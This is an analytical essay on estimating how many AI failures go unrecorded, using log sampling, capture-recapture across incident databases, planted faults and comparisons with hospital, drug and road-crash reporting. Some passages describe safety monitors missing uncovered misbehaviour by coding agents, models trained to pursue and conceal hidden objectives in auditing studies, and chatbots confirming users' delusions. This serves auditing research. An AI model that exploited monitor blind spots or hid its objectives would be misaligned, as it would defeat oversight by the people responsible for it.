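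The fall in deception is better established than either rate. If the monitor raises false alarms equally often for both models, removing them makes the improvement look larger. But the false alarm rates can differ. When OpenAI later compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, fabricated facts seemed to have become more common, but OpenAI suspected that its software for removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other.

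Factual errors are an even more ordinary failure. According to OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 20.6 per cent of GPT-4o's replies contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 11.6 per cent for the main GPT-5 model. Among the reasoning models, the share fell from 22.0 per cent for o3 to 4.8 per cent for GPT-5's reasoning model. The chart doesn't report the sensitivity or specificity of the labelling, but it adds to the evidence that OpenAI has partly corrected some diffuse failures.

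Anthropic's researchers have studied problems that users may not regard as failures. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations with the consumer version of Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or hand over personal decisions they might later regret. A small model discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the risk in the remaining 110,233 from none to severe.

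The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

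Labelling errors push this estimate both up and down. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the first model discarded about 12 per cent of those with moderate or severe potential. Allowing for similar losses would raise the estimate from 0.076 to about 0.086 per cent. False alarms could matter much more. Only about 1 per cent of the conversations that Opus graded were labelled severe, so if it wrongly graded one in 100 of them as severe, false alarms could account for the whole estimate.

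Sharma and colleagues checked Opus's grades against a human's on only 50 conversations. The two grades matched 74 per cent of the time and were within one grade of each other 96 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 50 conversations would have been consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 6 per cent. The true rate of severe cases is surely not zero, because summaries of them describe Claude confirming elaborate stories of persecution and telling users that they were prophets. But the researchers warn against treating their results as precise.

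They also found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general, which fits the higher ratings the agreeable chatbot received in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers looked for a trend in conversations that people had chosen to rate, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, the problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But the people who rate conversations may have changed over that year, and better models may have left users with fewer simple errors to report. The researchers therefore can't tell whether Claude's behaviour got worse. Two random samples taken a year apart could have helped to answer that question.

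OpenAI also uses samples of real traffic to forecast failure rates before it releases a model. It takes past conversations, has the new model write a new final reply, and labels the results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares these forecasts with the rates observed after release, for 60 combinations of failure category and model. The forecasts were more accurate than estimates from deliberately challenging prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. These six included all four categories where the real rate had changed by at least half, but only two of the five where it had changed less. This is some direct evidence that failure rates on challenging tests are often a poor guide to rates in ordinary use, which is the main doubt about the self-harm estimate.

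The same measurement procedure produces both the forecast and the later observed rate. If its classifier always misses some kind of failure, the two numbers can match exactly and both be too low.

### Failures that a random sample misses

Some harms leave no sign in a transcript, because someone who acts on bad advice and regrets it may never come back to tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, in order to protect privacy. They found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and they consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound.

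Other failures, like the bias in the health-risk algorithm, are visible only across many cases. An auditor can detect such a bias by comparing groups in a random sample of decisions, but only if the data include each person's group and the facts that should have decided the case. For this reason, Santoro argues that hospitals should break down their denominators by race, gender and insurance status, among other things.

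A classifier also tends to miss failures that its instructions don't cover. OpenAI measured this with a monitor that grades the behaviour of its internal coding agents from 0 to 4 for severity. Researchers removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, then showed it examples of that category. Of the examples that should have scored 3, the monitor still graded 95 per cent at 2 or higher, but it graded fewer than half at 3. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed many of the examples graded lower. The company says it is adding stages that flag unusual low-scoring cases for the reviewers.

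Users' reactions offer another way to find failures that no one has defined in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to infer from users' responses that a model has done something wrong, and what it did. This could reveal faults that annoy or puzzle people, but it should work less well for flattery and false reassurance, which users often like.

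The greatest practical obstacle is that outsiders can't draw a random sample of private conversations, so they depend on developers to choose which failures to measure and which results to publish. OpenAI has tested a possible substitute, a public collection of conversations called WildChat. Its researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. An outside group with access to the models could do the same, but older public conversations may not provoke the same failures as current private use. OpenAI checked this by comparing the results with rates from its own logs, using at least about 200,000 conversations per model, but an outside group has no such logs.

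## Estimating missing failures from overlapping records and planted faults

Outsiders can't sample a developer's logs, but they can compare public lists of failures. The more two separately compiled lists overlap, the fewer failures are probably missing from both. Capture-recapture methods, which biologists use to count wild animals, turn this overlap into an estimate of how many failures are missing.

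### The two-list estimate

Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, explain the simplest version. A biologist catches n1 animals, tags them and lets them go, then later catches n2 animals, of which m have tags. If every animal has the same chance of ending up in a catch, the tagged share of the second catch, m/n2, should be close to the tagged share of the whole population, n1/N. Solving for N gives:

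N = n1 × n2 / m

For AI failures, databases take the place of catches. Suppose database A lists 300 incidents, database B lists 200, and 120 appear in both. Database A contains 60 per cent of B's incidents, so it presumably contains about 60 per cent of all incidents, and the total is 300 × 200 / 120 = 500. Together the databases hold 380 different incidents, so 120 of the 500, or 24 per cent, appear in neither.

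Chance affects the overlap, and it matters more when the overlap is small. A refined formula that Berenberg and Bagrow use gives a total of 502 for these lists, with a standard error of about 23. For lists a tenth as long (30 and 20 incidents, sharing 12), it gives 52 with a standard error of about 8, which is proportionally much less precise. They applied the method to collections of statements about causes and effects, and estimated that these contained 5.77 per cent of all the causes and effects people recognise, with an error of 0.78 percentage points. For the links between causes and effects, where the overlap was tiny, the estimate was 0.198 per cent with an error of 0.174 points, so the true number of links could have been several times the estimated number or only about half of it.

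The formula needs four assumptions. The population must be closed, meaning that both lists draw on the same fixed set of failures. The researcher must match entries between the lists correctly. The lists must be independent, so that being in one doesn't change a failure's chance of being in the other. And all failures must have the same chance of entering a given list. AI incident databases break all four to some extent, and breaking the last two probably causes the most error in the estimate.

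### Databases that read the same news

Statisticians can express the dependence between two lists as an odds ratio, k. For an incident in database A, the odds of also being in B are 120 to 180. For an incident not in A, the odds of being in B are 80 to d, where d is the number of incidents missing from both. Dividing the first odds by the second gives k = 120d / (180 × 80), so d = 120k.

If the databases are independent, k is 1 and 120 incidents are missing. The number missing rises to 600 if k is 5. The following table also shows the possible range of the true correction rate, assuming developers corrected 304 of the 380 recorded incidents (80 per cent).

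| Odds ratio k | Missing incidents | Total | Unobserved share | Possible true correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 440 | 14% | 69–83% |
| 1 | 120 | 500 | 24% | 61–85% |
| 2 | 240 | 620 | 39% | 49–88% |
| 5 | 600 | 980 | 61% | 31–92% |
| 10 | 1,200 | 1,580 | 76% | 19–95% |

Every row fits the same two lists. Nobody can calculate k from the lists alone, because doing so requires d, the number the method is supposed to find.

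For the AI databases, k is very likely above 1. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor (AIM) probably draw on "substantially overlapping, though not identical, sources". Both are more likely to include a crash that makes the front pages than a failure that no journalist covers. When k is above 1, the simple estimate is too low.

In the extreme case, one list is a copy of part of another. Kumar and colleagues describe the MIT AI Incident Tracker as relabeling records from the AIID. Comparing the two would make m equal to n2 and N equal to n1, as if the AIID had missed nothing. The same problem makes Anthropic's repeated scans of its logs useless for estimating N, since the people who designed the later scan already knew the incidents from the earlier one.

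Dependence between databases can also make the estimate too high. If editors skip incidents that another database already covers, or if each database specialises in different kinds of failure, the overlap will be too small. This may happen with specialist collections, but it seems less important for general databases that rely on news.

### Why the estimate mostly counts conspicuous failures

Two databases compiled independently can still produce a badly wrong estimate if some failures are much easier to record than others. The invented year in the discussion of correction rates had 1,000 conspicuous failures, each with a 40 per cent chance of inclusion, and 9,000 diffuse ones, each with a 0.2 per cent chance. Suppose two databases independently record failures at these rates. Each will contain about 418 failures, and about 160 will appear in both, nearly all of them conspicuous. The estimate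 is then 418 × 418 / 160, or about 1,092 failures, when the true number is 10,000.

The estimate comes close to the number of conspicuous failures and leaves out almost all the diffuse ones. A researcher could not detect this from the two lists, because a population of 1,092 failures, each with a 38 per cent chance of entering each database, would produce the same numbers. This seriously limits the method as a test of the selection hypothesis, since a capture-recapture estimate only slightly larger than the record could mean either that the record is nearly complete or that the missing failures are of a kind that neither database ever records.

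Researchers can partly solve the problem by estimating each kind of failure separately. In the example, the estimate for conspicuous failures would be right. But each database contains only about 18 diffuse failures, and there is a 96 per cent chance that the two databases have none in common, in which case the formula would divide by zero. If one diffuse failure appeared in both, the estimate would be 18 × 18 / 1 = 324, still far below 9,000.

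Separate estimates could still test part of the selection hypothesis directly if researchers found out which recorded failures developers had corrected. Suppose the incidents in databases A and B divide as follows.

| | In A | In B | In both | Known | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 240 | 170 | 110 | 300 | 371 |
| Not corrected | 60 | 30 | 10 | 80 | 180 |
| All, from separate estimates | 300 | 200 | 120 | 380 | 551 |

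The apparent correction rate is 300 out of 380, or 79 per cent. The estimated true rate is 371 out of 551, or 67 per cent, because uncorrected failures overlap less between records and so appear to be missing more often. An estimated rate higher than the apparent one would count against the hypothesis. Either result would still leave out most silent fixes.

### Lower bounds and additional lists

The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound that allows for unequal chances. It uses f1, the number of failures that appear exactly once across many sources, and f2, the number that appear exactly twice. If reports of a failure arrive at random at an average rate λ, its chance of appearing in no report is e^−λ. Its chance of appearing once is λe^−λ, and its chance of appearing twice is λ²e^−λ/2. When every failure has the same rate, the expected numbers satisfy f0 = f1² / (2 × f2), where f0 is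 the number that never appear. When rates differ, a standard result called the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that f0 must be at least this large:

f0 ≥ f1² / (2 × f2)

For example, if 200 failures appear once, 50 appear twice and 30 appear more often, at least about 400 are missing and the total is at least 680. Many single appearances suggest that the search is far from complete. But a correct lower bound can still be of little use. With the two databases of 418 failures, the two-list version of Chao's formula gives at least 416 missing failures, when the real number is 9,324.

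With three or more lists, researchers can also estimate some of the dependence between them. Suppose someone compiles separate lists of AI failures from news reports, court files and research papers, with these results.

| Lists that contain the failure | Number of failures |
|---|---|
| News, courts and research | 40 |
| News and courts only | 60 |
| News and research only | 30 |
| Courts and research only | 20 |
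| News only | 150 |
| Courts only | 80 |
| Research only | 60 |
| None | Unknown |

If all three lists were independent, the best estimate would be 600 failures, of which 160 are missing. But that model predicts only about 23 failures in all three lists, and there are 40. Among the 150 failures in the research list, the odds ratio between news and courts is (40 × 60) / (30 × 20) = 4. Failures that reach the news are therefore more likely to reach a court, which helps to explain the excess. If the same ratio holds for failures outside the research list, 800 are missing and the total is 1,240.

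This model fits the seven known numbers perfectly, but it depends on an assumption about failures outside the research list. A ratio of 2 among those failures would mean 400 missing failures, and a ratio of 8 would mean 1,600. Both alternatives also fit the data perfectly. A fourth list would let researchers check some of these possibilities, but failures absent from every list would always remain unobserved.

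*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) applies a more flexible model to a record much like an AI incident database. The Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's migration agency, recorded 1,562 deadly incidents on this route from 2014 to 2025. Each record names the sources that reported the incident, which Zens and Sigman sorted into four lists: international organisations, governments, aid groups, and the media. Their model allows the lists to depend on one another and the chance of inclusion to vary with the year and the number of deaths. Its 95 per cent range for the total number of incidents, including unrecorded ones, is 2,170 to 2,952, so the database probably contains between 53 and 72 per cent of them.

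Zens and Sigman found that incidents with fewer deaths were less likely to reach the record, the same sort of selection suspected in the record of AI failures. Their method also has a weakness that would affect estimates of missing AI failures. One team collected all the reports, so the four lists are not truly separate, and a missing media label may mean only that the team stopped looking for articles once it had a UN report. Zens and Sigman therefore define their result as the number of incidents missing from this particular database and stress that it depends on the model's assumptions.

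Capture-recapture estimates only the failures that the existing channels could have picked up but happened to miss. No model can estimate how many failures had no chance of entering any list. For example, biased scoring systems that nobody ever examines would leave every number in the table unchanged, however many there were.

### What the AI databases would need

No published study appears to have used capture-recapture on the AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC repository. Mengesha and colleagues cite an epidemiology paper on the method but do not apply it. Several other studies have combined the databases without publishing the overlap needed for an estimate.

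*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks the most promising study at first, because it covers only incidents involving children and uses all three databases. The researchers collected 1,331 incidents in which a child was harmed or plausibly at risk. About a third involved sexualised depictions of children or their sexual exploitation. The researchers attributed 779 incidents mainly to the way people designed, deployed or governed a system and only 196 to technical failures of a model, although their coders agreed only moderately on causes. They warn that the ranking of harms reflects what becomes public.

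Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 incidents from AIM, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AIID. These numbers add up to exactly 1,331, so each incident is counted under only one database. They excluded duplicates but do not report how many incidents appeared in more than one database, so readers can't tell from these totals whether an incident credited to AIM was also in the AIID.

The merged collection that Allmendinger and colleagues used for their study of company filings has a similar gap. Of its 9,001 incidents, 2,872 come from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from AIM. The AIM total excludes entries that duplicate an incident in the other two databases, so it can't serve as n1 or n2. Anyone who recovered the origin of each merged record from the researchers' released data could calculate the overlap.

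The estimated total depends heavily on how many incidents appear in both databases. In May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene, the AIAAIC repository contained 905 incidents and the AIID 657. The simple formula would give a total of about 2,000 if they had 300 incidents in common, and about 5,900 if they had 100. Either total would be hard to interpret, because the AIAAIC repository also includes controversies that the AIID would exclude.

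Even a correct overlap might reveal little, as the self-harm cases show. For 2025, the AIID contained six individual cases and AIM three. The estimate would be six cases if all three AIM cases were also in the AIID, and 18 if only one was. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues estimated 4 million bad conversations from usage figures. News-based databases mainly pick up cases that end in a death, an injury or a lawsuit, so capture-recapture would estimate only the total number of such cases.

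### Matching entries across databases

Counting the overlap requires deciding which entries describe the same failure, and matching errors can change the estimate substantially. In the example with 120 shared incidents, missing 30 of the matches would reduce m to 90 and raise the estimate from 500 to 667. Wrongly matching another 30 pairs would increase m to 150 and lower the estimate to 400.

Because of AIM's four-day window, one long-running lawsuit can produce several entries. If database A were AIM and contained 60 such leftover duplicates, it would appear to have 360 incidents instead of 300, and the estimate would rise from 500 to 600. Unmatched duplicates raise the estimate and shared news sources lower it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

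Allmendinger and colleagues first joined entries that shared an AIID number or an article's web address. They then used software to group entries with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model to decide which of those described the same incident. The model had to keep entries separate when in doubt, because a wrong match erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate. This rule is sensible for building a collection, but it would bias a capture-recapture estimate, because every missed match makes the overlap too small and the estimated total too large.

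Dates are another source of error. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the date a harm began and the date a database gave it, the database's date was a median of 117 days later. Two databases could easily give the same event dates further apart than the 45-day limit, and the software would then match the entries only if they shared an article or a number. In the data on children, AIM entries have a full date, but entries from the other two databases usually have only a year.

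Other researchers have used similar methods on single collections. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) began with 895 social media reports of AI systems apparently scheming against their users. Software grouped similar posts, then merged groups about the same product and action within 60 days, and the researchers checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. They acknowledge that they may have missed duplicates and merged separate incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links each new report to existing AIID incidents, which could also help match entries between databases.

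Careful matching matters more when new collections combine older ones. The Austrian newspaper Heute reports that a register called ai-incidents.eu opened with 25,824 records from seven collections, including the AIID and the OECD's database, and that several records can describe the same event. The register is also meant to show whether each problem has been fixed. If those labels prove reliable, researchers could use them to estimate corrected and uncorrected failures separately, but only after removing the duplicates.

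There is also a way to avoid matching altogether. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, consider two inspectors who examine the same series of products and report only how many defects each one found in each product. If both inspectors detect most defects, their counts will rise and fall together. If they miss most of them, the counts will vary more independently. The average number of defects per product is then:

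average defects = (A's average count × B's average count) / covariance of their counts

In simulations with a true average of 10 defects, one inspector detected 40 per cent of the defects and the other 70 per cent. Estimates from 100 products averaged 10.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and estimates from 500 products averaged 10.1 with a standard deviation of 1.0.

The method is poorly suited to the AIID and AIM, with each month treated as a product and the databases as the inspectors. It assumes that the average number of defects stays constant and that the inspectors work independently. But monthly AI incidents have been growing, and a scandal can draw attention to AI failures of every kind in both databases. Both effects make the databases' counts move together more closely, so the databases would look more complete than they are. The method is better suited to two auditors who examine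 the same batches of chatbot conversations.

### How to carry out a study of the three databases

A useful study would begin with a narrow population, such as physical injuries involving a chatbot or a robot in the United States in 2024. The researchers would apply one definition to all three databases and wait at least a year after the period ended for late reports. They would remove duplicates within each database, match entries between databases, and have people check random samples of matched and rejected pairs to estimate the error rate.

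They would then record which kinds of source had reported each incident, as Zens and Sigman did. Court files, regulators' reports and research papers are probably less dependent on one another than three databases that rely mainly on the news. Kumar and colleagues' registry of agent failures is a possible starting point because they recorded every duplicate they merged, although their sources are not independent either.

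The researchers would also need to make separate estimates for more and less severe incidents, try several models of dependence, and publish the whole range of results, because a single total would give a false sense of precision.

Researchers could test the method on self-driving car crashes before relying on it elsewhere. They could estimate the number of reportable crashes in 2025 from the overlap between the AIID and AIM, without using the US regulator's file of 1,021 crashes for that year, and then compare the estimate with the file after removing its duplicates. If the estimate came to only a few hundred, that would be direct evidence of how much shared news coverage and unequal chances of being recorded reduce it. The correction would apply only to crashes, but no comparable check seems possible for most other AI failures.

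### Planting faults

Auditors who have access to an AI system can create the marked population themselves. They put a known number of planted faults into a copy of the system or its logs, ask other people to look for faults, and calculate the share of planted faults those people find. Suppose the searchers find 12 of 20 planted faults and 30 natural ones. They found 60 per cent of the planted faults, so if natural faults are equally hard to find, there are about 30 / 0.6 = 50 natural faults, of which 20 remain undiscovered.

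The same formula applies here, with the 20 planted faults as the tagged animals and the 42 faults found as the second catch. Twelve of the faults found were planted, so the estimated total is 20 × 42 / 12 = 70 faults, 50 of them natural. With so few planted faults, luck has a large effect on the estimate. Finding 12 of 20 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 81 per cent for the detection rate, which corresponds to between 37 and 83 natural faults.

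Planting faults has an important advantage over comparing public lists because it doesn't depend on journalists, courts or volunteers. An auditor can plant a diffuse fault, such as slightly worse medical advice for one group of patients, and test whether a search can find it. If the searchers find none of 20 such planted faults, their failure to find natural ones is very weak evidence that none exist.

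In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a fault in a language model by training it to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned of 52 such errors from invented documents, which claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit most of these errors, and it also exploited some they had left out of this training. This suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits. They also trained it to conceal the objective.

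Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that found the objective could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and they used both, along with tests of its behaviour. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its answers, which is about as much access as most outsiders have.

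This result doesn't show that auditors find 75 per cent of hidden faults, since all the teams looked for the same fault and knew they were in an auditing exercise. It is better evidence that access matters, but even that evidence is weak because only one team had restricted access.

*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), provides a much larger set of planted faults: 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Asking the models about their behaviour directly doesn't reveal it. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools and did best with tools that used other models to generate varied test questions. Some tools that worked well on their own helped the agent less than expected.

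The detection rate also depended strongly on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The agent found it more easily in models that learned it from invented documents than in those that learned it from examples of the behaviour. Stronger training against confessing made it harder to find. The same search can therefore seem thorough or poor depending on the planting method, and nobody knows which method produces faults most like natural ones.

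### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

If natural faults are harder to find than planted ones, the estimate will be too low. In the example, if the detection rate for natural faults were 30 per cent instead of 60, there would be 100 natural faults instead of 50. If natural faults were easier to find, with a detection rate of 90 per cent, there would be about 33.

Planted faults may be too easy to find because the people who plant them must first think of them. Searchers with similar training are likely to think of the same things, and they look harder when they know there is something to find. One strange behaviour trained into a model on purpose may also leave clearer traces than an accidental side effect of ordinary training. A natural fault may consist of many slightly worse answers that don't add up to any behaviour a person could easily describe.

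But planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The models in both experiments learned to conceal their behaviour, whereas most natural faults involve no concealment. When a routing error makes Claude's answers worse, for instance, users can notice and complain. And when a fault appears only in a short experiment, people don't have months of use in which to come across it.

Existing tests often differ from natural failures in simpler ways. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 constructed attacks on AI agents. An attacker triggers the failure in every InjecAgent case, and the cases cover only three of the 12 parts into which the registry divides an agent system. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker. A monitor could therefore detect nearly all the constructed attacks and still miss most of the mistakes an agent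 makes without an attacker.

Auditors could make planted faults more realistic by reintroducing real ones that engineers have corrected, such as the errors in Claude's servers, in a test copy of the system. They could vary how often each fault occurs and how visible its symptoms are, then calculate a separate detection rate for each level of difficulty. However, auditors can reuse only faults that somebody has already found, so a collection of real faults will again overrepresent those that are easy to find. Including some that were discovered only by accident or after a long delay would reduce this bias but not remove it.

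## What other fields learned by counting unreported failures

Hospitals, drug regulators and road agencies depend on incomplete reports of harm. In each field, researchers have compared the reports with a fuller count. These comparisons show how large a share of harm can go unreported and whether severe failures are more likely to be reported than mild ones.

### Hospital reports and patients' charts

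US hospitals ask their staff to file a report when medical care harms a patient. Classen, Resar and colleagues (*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, 2011) compared these reports with the charts of 795 randomly chosen adults admitted to three large hospitals in October 2004. Reviewers searched each chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, and investigated whenever they found one. They identified 354 injuries from medical care, while an automated search of discharge codes found 35 and staff had reported four.

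Two of the four reports concerned permanent injuries and the other two concerned longer hospital stays. Although these hospitals had all invested heavily in patient safety, staff reported none of the cases in which a patient died or needed life-saving treatment.

The three counts add up to 393, the combined total that Classen and colleagues give, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers credited each event to only one method. Readers therefore can't use the overlap for a capture-recapture estimate. But at one hospital, a team also reviewed everything known about the same patients. Compared with that review, the chart method had identified 95 per cent of the patients with at least one injury, and voluntary reports none.

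*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) is a national study by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Reviewers examined the records of 780 randomly chosen patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. They found 302 harmful events and asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured each one. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14 per cent. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the hospitals were answering two years later and may have lost or withheld some reports.

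Severity made no detectable difference to whether staff reported an event. They had reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. The kind of event mattered much more. Staff reported every fall, but only one of 17 catheter-related harms, such as infections. Unlike a fall, an infection develops over days and may look like an ordinary complication. Administrators said staff often didn't think an event was reportable if they saw no error, expected the side effect or met it frequently. Some administrators also worried that underreporting could draw resources towards falls and away from harms such as blood clots, which develop slowly and are harder to detect.

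This is good evidence for the first claim of the selection hypothesis, that some kinds of failure are much more likely than others to be included in the record. It also shows that conspicuousness is distinct from severity, although 18 severe events are too few to rule out a modest effect of severity.

A later study suggests that hospitals now capture more. It followed 299 harmful events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and received answers about 266. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals missed 49 per cent and that the inspector general couldn't tell whether they had captured another 16 per cent. They therefore captured between about 35 and 51 per cent. They were again no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half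 of Patient Harm Events*, they often missed events because they defined harm too narrowly.

Hospitals seem to have found many of the captured events by looking for them. Reviews of medical records flagged 54 per cent of these events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40 per cent. The rise from 14 per cent therefore doesn't necessarily mean that staff became more willing to report.

Both studies also looked at how hospitals responded to the events they captured. Of the 40 events captured in 2008, 28 led to an investigation and five to a change of policy. For 2018, the inspector general had enough information on 48 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made improvements after 11. Some events may have needed no new policy, and a new policy doesn't always stop the harm, but these figures give reason not to assume that organisations correct most of the failures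 they record. Neither study gives a correction rate for the events that hospitals missed, so they don't test the second claim of the selection hypothesis.

### Drug side effects

Drug regulators collect reports from doctors, patients and companies who suspect that a drug has caused harm. The usual estimate of how much harm goes unreported comes from a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, which compared these reports with closer monitoring in hospitals and general practice. The review covered 37 studies from 12 countries, and *Why are there deadly drugs?* gives its main result as a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent.

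Hazell and Shakir found that serious adverse drug reactions were reported more often than others in some settings. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was still about 95 per cent for serious reactions.

Doctors can fail to report even conspicuous drug reactions, such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 per cent of 674 cases over six years. The condition is hard to overlook, so doctors probably detected most of these cases but didn't report them. Reporting was much better at one Australian centre, where doctors had reported 71.6 per cent of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

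Attention can change which drug reactions doctors report. *Multifaceted interventions for improving spontaneous reporting of adverse drug reactions* describes a Chinese hospital that began encouraging reports in July 2011, with an emphasis on serious reactions. In the five and a half years before, the hospital recorded 557 reactions, 21 of them serious. In the next four years and five months, it recorded 832, 258 of them serious. The overall reporting rate hardly changed, but the share of serious reactions rose from 4 to 31 per cent. Someone who saw only these reports might have concluded that the hospital's drugs had become much more dangerous. The study compares one hospital before and after a campaign, so a real change in patients or drugs could also have contributed.

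Reports on surgical robots are similarly hard to interpret. Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports to the US drug and device regulator from 2000 to 2013. Reported events rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, but reported injuries and deaths had stayed at around 83 per 100,000 since 2007. Perhaps the robots malfunctioned more often without hurting more people, or perhaps manufacturers became more willing to report minor faults. Manufacturers and distributors filed 98 per cent of the reports. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds. None of these drug and device studies isolates the effect of news coverage, so they support only the broader point that reporting habits can change independently of harm.

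### Road crashes and Tesla's data

Road crashes are more likely to be reported when they are severe. The US road-safety regulator estimated in 2023, partly from a telephone survey, that about 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage go unreported to the police, compared with about 32 per cent of crashes with injuries. An injured person often needs an ambulance or makes an insurance claim, and either can bring in the police.

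Carcass counts provide a check on reported collisions with animals that doesn't depend on drivers' memories. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Montana, where the transport department counted 60,858 carcasses over a decade while the highway patrol logged 23,718 collisions, or about 2.6 carcasses for every recorded collision. The paper also notes that in 2013 North Dakota began requiring reports only for crashes that injured or killed someone. This change cut reported wildlife collisions from 3,488 a year to 133, a drop of 96 per cent.

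In aviation, by contrast, US reporting systems capture an estimated 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, according to a figure cited by Wei and Heim (2025) in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff alone supply 7 per cent of the reports. A nearly complete record is therefore possible, at least for a sudden physical event that many professionals can notice.

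A developer can miss crashes even when its product sends it data, as happened with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. When the US road-safety regulator closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it found that Tesla received data mainly from crashes in which an airbag or another explosive safety device had gone off. The car also needed a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna to send the data. The regulator concluded that Tesla was unaware of some crashes, including severe ones. Airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record, though that figure covers all makes of car and doesn't measure the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla detected.

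Dividing Tesla's known crashes by its cars' total mileage would therefore make Autopilot look safer than it is. In August 2025, the regulator opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes several months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### What carries over to AI

Researchers can't use these studies to calculate the true number of AI failures from the number recorded. The share of events captured by the incomplete reporting systems ranged from about 1 per cent in Classen and colleagues' three hospitals to 91 per cent for collisions between wildlife and aircraft. AI systems differ from one another at least as much as hospitals do from airports, so researchers would need to check each kind of failure separately.

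The hospital checks worked because doctors and nurses write down a patient's condition whether or not anyone has made a mistake, so reviewers could return years later and recognise harm that staff hadn't reported. AI logs often lack the equivalent information, and some systems keep no log at all. A chatbot's log contains the advice it gave but usually not what the user did next. A lender's file on a rejected applicant may contain a credit score but not whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

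Even charts have this problem when harm appears late. Administrators told the inspector general that 5 per cent of the events in the 2008 sample went unreported because symptoms appeared only after the patient left hospital. To measure the later effects of a chatbot's advice, an auditor would have to follow users over time with their consent, or link the logs to other records.

Some research designs could transfer to AI more easily. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared the number of reactions people reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number found by active surveillance per 10,000 doses used. A chatbot developer could compare complaints per million conversations with the failures found in a random sample of a million. The developer would not need to match complaints to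 particular conversations, which avoids one of the main difficulties in comparing incident databases.

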